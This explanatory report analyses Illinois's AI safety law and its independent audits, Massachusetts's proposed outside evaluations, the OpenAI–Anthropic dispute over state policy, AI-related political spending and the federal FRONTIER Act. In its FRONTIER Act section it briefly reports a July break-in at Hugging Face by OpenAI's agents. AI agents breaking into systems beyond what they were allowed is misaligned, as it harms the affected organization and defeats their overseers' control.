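Before Pritzker signed the bill, two technology trade associations asked him to veto it. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) repeated TechNet and Kudon's complaint about missing standards and accreditation, and argued that this made the audit rule impossible to obey because developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties. If Pritzker liked the rest of the bill, NetChoice asked him to strike only the audit rule with an amendatory veto, which proposes changes to a bill. He signed the bill with the audit rule included.

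Under the law, auditors check whether a company did what Section 10 and its own framework require. This gives them something definite to measure against, although NetChoice was right that they have no accepted standards for frontier model safety. In earlier testimony, NetChoice (2026) had objected to the vague term "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which comes from SB 3261 and is not in the version of SB 315 that became law.

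The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made a more careful case in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It wanted Illinois to find out first whether qualified auditors existed, what standards they would use, how to keep their work consistent and whether the state should license them. Otherwise, CCIA argued, the audits could become "process for process's sake". Virginia had recently ordered a study of similar questions.

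The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the delay until 2028 gives everyone time to prepare, and that the law will encourage firms to develop the necessary skills. This is plausible, because few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. But the delay may be too short, and Illinois has committed to audits before knowing how good they will be. CCIA's approach also had a drawback, because developers would have checked their own compliance during the study.

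Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, considered who might conduct the audits. Large accounting firms know how to check an organization against a written set of controls, but they need to add expertise in frontier models. AI evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models instead of auditing companies, and many have research relationships with the developers. The law forbids a financial interest, which a research relationship does not always involve, so the column went too far in describing such relationships as the one arrangement the law forbids.

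Malackowski and Malackowski compare the situation to the early days of electricity. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty ones were burning down buildings and manufacturers insisted that theirs were safe. The Malackowskis expect a profession of AI auditors to develop in a similar way, with its own standards, peer review and ways to discipline bad auditors. They have a commercial interest in this because they co-founded an AI assurance company.

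No licensing board can punish a lenient audit firm for missing a problem, so the lack of an auditing profession is more likely to make audits weak than impossible.

### Preparations and possible challenges

California began to fill this gap in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Illinois does not require developers to use a registered auditor, but the registry could help them find one, and registration might help show that an auditor is competent. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggested that the Illinois emergency agency could issue nonbinding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

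The agency must first create the form for disclosure statements, estimate the fees, and set up both a way to report incidents and a confidential channel for summaries about internal use. The act sets no separate deadlines for most of this work, but developers' duties to file and report begin on January 1, 2027.

Law firms have advised developers to use the extra year before the audits to prepare. Latham & Watkins recommends looking for auditors early, because few firms are likely to have both the technical knowledge and the independence that the law requires. It suggests considering companies that already audit cybersecurity. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028. A developer could probably keep the results private, since the publication rule covers only the audits that the act requires. But if the trial audit revealed a serious weakness and the developer ignored it, the report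 could become evidence against the developer in a later negligence suit.

A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois act if the agency approves one that is about as strict and requires independent audits. California and New York accept federal substitutes only for their incident reporting rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither state requires the substitute to include audits. The voluntary federal review of new models that President Trump ordered in June 2026 does not appear to qualify. A developer that chose an approved federal standard and then broke it would also violate the Illinois act. By contrast, overlapping federal requirements, however weak, would have ended SB 3444 entirely.

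The federal government could also challenge the act in court. Trump's December 2025 executive order called for lawsuits against state AI laws, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no sign of bringing one. In July, WSGR Data Advisor wrote that there had been no federal challenge to California's or New York's law, but that the audits might make the Illinois act a more likely target. If a court struck down the audit rule, the rest of the act could survive because its provisions are severable. Developers would still have to publish and follow their frameworks, but no outsider would have to check their compliance.

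## The two companies' contest over state AI law after Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315, but OpenAI wanted other states to copy the law, while Anthropic wanted the next state to go further. By August 2026 they were on opposite sides again, over a bill in Massachusetts.

OpenAI's "reverse federalism" depends on states passing nearly the same law. Terms.Law (2026), a legal commentary site, attributes the term to Chris Lehane and notes that OpenAI pressed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to match California's AI safety law rather than go further.

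According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told Politico in July that some in the industry think of state policy as "a way to create a ceiling for federal legislation". He said Anthropic, by contrast, did not just want to support the same bill in every state. Terms.Law calls Anthropic's approach a ratchet, because each state can demand more than the one before.

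Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Transformer in May that safety advocates have "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". If Congress offers a weak federal law in exchange for preemption, advocates who already have yearly audits in Illinois can refuse the deal.

SB 315 suited both strategies, because it copied most of California's law and added the audit. The Massachusetts proposal adds much more.

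### Independent evaluators in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development package, which it passed just after midnight on July 24, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules that divided the companies come from an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). It would require large frontier developers to:

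- hire an auditor every year to check their compliance, in nearly the same terms as the Illinois law
- publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models and update it at least every 180 days
- hire outside evaluators to make their own assessment of those risks at least every 120 days

The main change is the evaluations. An Illinois auditor can find that a developer complied even if it released a dangerous model. A Massachusetts evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and would have to assess how dangerous they are and how far they could automate AI research. It would also have to state whether it disagreed with the developer's own report. The evaluator would publish its findings, with some redactions, within 30 days of giving them to the developer.

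Massachusetts could not use the findings to halt AI development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). They could still matter in court, because a warning the developer ignored would be good evidence of recklessness.

The amendment also has stricter independence rules than Illinois. An evaluator or auditor could not depend financially on the developer and would have to disclose its other recent work for the developer to the attorney general. The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators and could rate them. The standards would address the complaint in Illinois that nobody had set any for auditors. But the attorney general would have a year to produce the plan, and evaluations could start as early as January 1, 2027. The first evaluators might therefore begin work before the standards existed.

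Fernandez called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It closely follows what Anthropic had asked for in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by the company, proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and that at least one qualified outside evaluator review them.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistent rules cause "confusion" and don't make anyone safer. He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers feared.

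The warning about delay is weak because the amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. A developer could release a model the day after one evaluation and not face another for almost four months. This is a weakness in the proposal, because a dangerous model could be on sale for months before an evaluator examined it. The evaluations would still take up safety staff's time. A developer that updated its risk report only every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, because the amendment also requires one after each report.

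Fowler's complaint about inconsistency is stronger, but it doesn't apply to the audit, because one auditor could probably check compliance with both states' laws. The extra cost would come from the risk reports and evaluations. Whether these are worth the cost depends mainly on how much an outsider can learn about a model's dangers in a few weeks.

OpenAI wrote to the Massachusetts negotiators on August 18 and 19, asking them to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Information. Google also opposed the independent evaluations that the Massachusetts bill would require, while AI safety groups joined Anthropic in supporting them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

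The letters show how far OpenAI's preferred baseline had moved. OpenAI had asked New York to match California, which requires no audit. After Illinois required one, OpenAI asked Massachusetts to match Illinois. A company that always asks states to match the existing standard ends up supporting whatever the last state added, so Anthropic's strategy was changing what OpenAI could achieve with its own.

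The evaluation requirement may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House passed its version of the package 148 to 2 with no rules on frontier AI. Six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30 and had not agreed as of early December. The bill will expire unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027. Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal did not include the AI rules, would also have to accept them.

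### The money behind the two sides

The 2026 elections gave both camps another way to influence AI law, through political spending. Some of the money came from the companies, but much came from their executives, employees and investors, and news reports often don't distinguish between these sources.

Anthropic spent its own money. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Public First also has a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Transformer reported in July that Dario Amodei had given it $1 million. Four of Anthropic's technical staff gave a further $2.15 million:

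- Peter Lofgren, $999,900
- Shauna Kravec, $500,000
- Jan Leike, $400,000
- Nicholas Joseph, $250,000

Anthropic's employees also fund a smaller committee, AnthroPAC, which raised more than $275,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Its early spending slightly favored Republicans.

On the other side, the largest known sums came from investors. Leading the Future, the super PAC whose advocacy arm is Build American AI, supports "tech friendly" candidates. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer reported in May that a New York Times analysis had found Andreessen Horowitz to be the biggest donor in the midterms. The firm had given $115.5 million across all recipients, including Leading the Future.

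Transformer has described Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI, but Brockman donated as an individual. OpenAI began distancing itself from the super PAC in May. In early June, OpenAI said that it "does not direct the activities" of the group or have "visibility into their operations", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. It added that groups advocating on AI should not use tactics such as astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The same week, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm admitted to fake Twitter accounts, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. The nonprofit called them parody accounts run by an outside vendor.

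OpenAI was separate from Leading the Future, but not completely. Lehane told Wired in May that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would love to see money out of politics, but when pressed about Brockman's donations, he cited the need to "fight back" against competitors. Transformer pointed out that Leading the Future was older than the Public First network, so it could not have begun as a response to that network.

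The connection was awkward for OpenAI because in April 2026 it was citing its work with New York lawmakers while its president was helping to fund the super PAC, which opposed one of them. The super PAC had named Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

By July, some OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that explicitly opposes Leading the Future.

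The two networks were not strictly divided by party. Leading the Future spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, and by early August it or its advocacy arm had endorsed 43 candidates from both parties. Leading the Future and Public First both planned to support Kevin Hern, a Republican, in Oklahoma.

In San Francisco, Public First Action gave $500,000 to a super PAC opposing Saikat Chakrabarti, who was running for Congress against Scott Wiener. Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, finished first in the June primary, and Chakrabarti did not reach the runoff. The donation may have helped Wiener, but the super PAC had other wealthy backers, and he was already a well-known state senator.

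In August, Anthropic's employees also gave nearly $10,000 to the speaker of the Massachusetts House, Ron Mariano, and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). Michlewitz is one of the six negotiators deciding whether the AI rules survive. The sums are small for a company of Anthropic's size, but their timing suggests an effort to win over the House, which had left the rules out.

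It is hard to show that any of this money changed a law. The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 to pass SB 315, which a coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed.

### Federal proposals to replace the state laws

Congress could end the contest by overriding state AI laws. President Trump had been urging it to do so, and the White House sent it legislative recommendations in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. When Trump threatened state AI laws in June, SB 315's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, responded, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent" (Fortune, 2026).

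The White House's system for testing models is voluntary and does not replace state law. The administration finished the rules in the summer but did not publish them. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported that only participating companies had seen them, secrecy that both safety advocates and opponents of regulation criticized.

The most detailed proposal in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in early June and would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Critics said this could block some child safety laws. On June 16, 203 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove the preemption of state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

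In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its yearly compliance audit is worded much like the Illinois law's, which supports Wisor's view that state laws increase the concessions needed for a federal deal. The bill would also have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations", and the biggest developers would have to hire one to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

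| | Illinois law | Massachusetts Senate proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of compliance | From 2028 | From 2027 | From one year after enactment |
| Outside judgment of the risks | None | At least every 120 days | Ongoing, for the biggest developers |
| Who sets standards for the outsiders | Nobody | Attorney general | Commerce Department, through licenses |
| Can the government stop a model? | No | No | Yes, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

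The bill classifies a developer as "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could therefore face federal audits but fall below Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. The verification rule applies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the Illinois law in other ways. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the Illinois definition might have missed. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop using or releasing a model, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up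 to 90 days.

In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. A court would probably conclude that Congress meant to displace all three laws, because the bill forbids states to enforce such laws as well as to adopt them, though a state might argue that duties already in force are not "new". The bill would also displace the evaluations in Massachusetts. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules.

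Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this preemption would never expire, unlike the three-year version in the first draft. The group welcomed the government's power to intervene but criticized the bill for letting developers decide whether a risky model's benefits justify its release.

The preemption would also leave a gap, because it would bar state rules for developers of AI models generally, while the federal duties would apply only to developers that have trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If a company that had never crossed the threshold found a way to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that could help design a pathogen, it would have no federal duty to publish a safety framework, and no state could impose one.

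### What the FRONTIER Act would do to liability

The bill does not shield developers from liability as SB 3444 would. It preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. These should include negligence and product liability laws, so victims could still sue a careless developer.

A state law that made AI developers strictly liable would be less secure, because it would single them out. It would probably survive anyway, since it would deal with compensation rather than transparency, audits or incident reports.

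The bill would also leave states free to pass new liability shields, because it forbids only laws that impose obligations on developers. Illinois could lose its safety law and still enact another version of SB 3444, though it would have to drop the original's clause on overlapping federal requirements.

The FRONTIER Act does contain a different liability shield, for the verification organizations. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed organization had assessed it, nobody could sue the organization under state or federal law for the resulting losses, except in cases of death or serious physical injury. In those cases, victims or their representatives could sue in federal court, but they would have to prove "willful misconduct" by clear and convincing evidence.

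The bill sets a very high bar for willful misconduct, using a definition from a law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies. Among other things, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose. An organization that followed its legal obligations and the department's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

Suppose a verification organization skips a promised test for biological risks to save time and approves the developer's precautions, and the model then contributes to 300 deaths. The families could sue the developer for negligence, but they almost certainly could not sue the organization, even for recklessness. A business that lost a factory in the disaster could not sue the organization at all, because the exception does not cover property damage. If the developer had to pay the families $1.5 billion, it could not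 recover any of that from the organization either.

This shield is stronger for the organizations it protects than SB 3444's, which kept liability for recklessness. But it is easier to defend, because the developer that built the model and profited from it would remain liable. An organization with $50 million in revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms might enter the business without protection. The Commerce Department would also have to revoke an organization's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

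Even so, the protection seems broader than necessary. Congress could cap what an organization owes for carelessness and require it to insure up to the cap, much as the SAFETY Act does for makers of anti-terrorism technology. That would give victims some compensation and insurers a reason to monitor the organization's work.

In May, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked federal officials to give OpenAI and Anthropic a safe harbor from antitrust claims if they worked together on safety evaluations. The safe harbor would not affect lawsuits by people injured by a model.

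### What each company wants from Congress

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal policy in early June. It proposed mandatory evaluations of the most capable models by CAISI, the federal testing center, but said the center should not be able to "approve or block deployments". Anthropic's framework, released the same month, would give an agency ways to block dangerous models. On June 10, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

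The FRONTIER Act would give each company part of what it wanted. OpenAI would get a single national standard, but the government would have the power to stop models. Anthropic would get outside assessment of the largest developers' precautions, but it could no longer persuade states to add stronger versions of the same duties.

By August, a separate framework in the Senate Commerce Committee had stalled because Senator Maria Cantwell and Anthropic disagreed with parts of it. Obernolte was pushing for a House committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

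Despite their dispute in Massachusetts, OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal rules for frontier models, accept yearly audits and think outsiders should test the most capable models. In June, Altman and Amodei joined Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, in urging Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Screening could make it harder to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon.

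The two companies may even be moving closer on whether anyone should be able to stop a release. In a July essay, Hassabis proposed a national standards body and said models should eventually have to pass its review before release in the United States. Both Altman and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, praised the essay. They did not necessarily endorse every detail, but the plan goes well beyond OpenAI's blueprint, which had rejected a government power to block releases a month earlier.

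On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the technology. A liability shield like SB 3444's would probably not have helped the companies, because the nonprofits want to prevent a disaster rather than collect damages after one.
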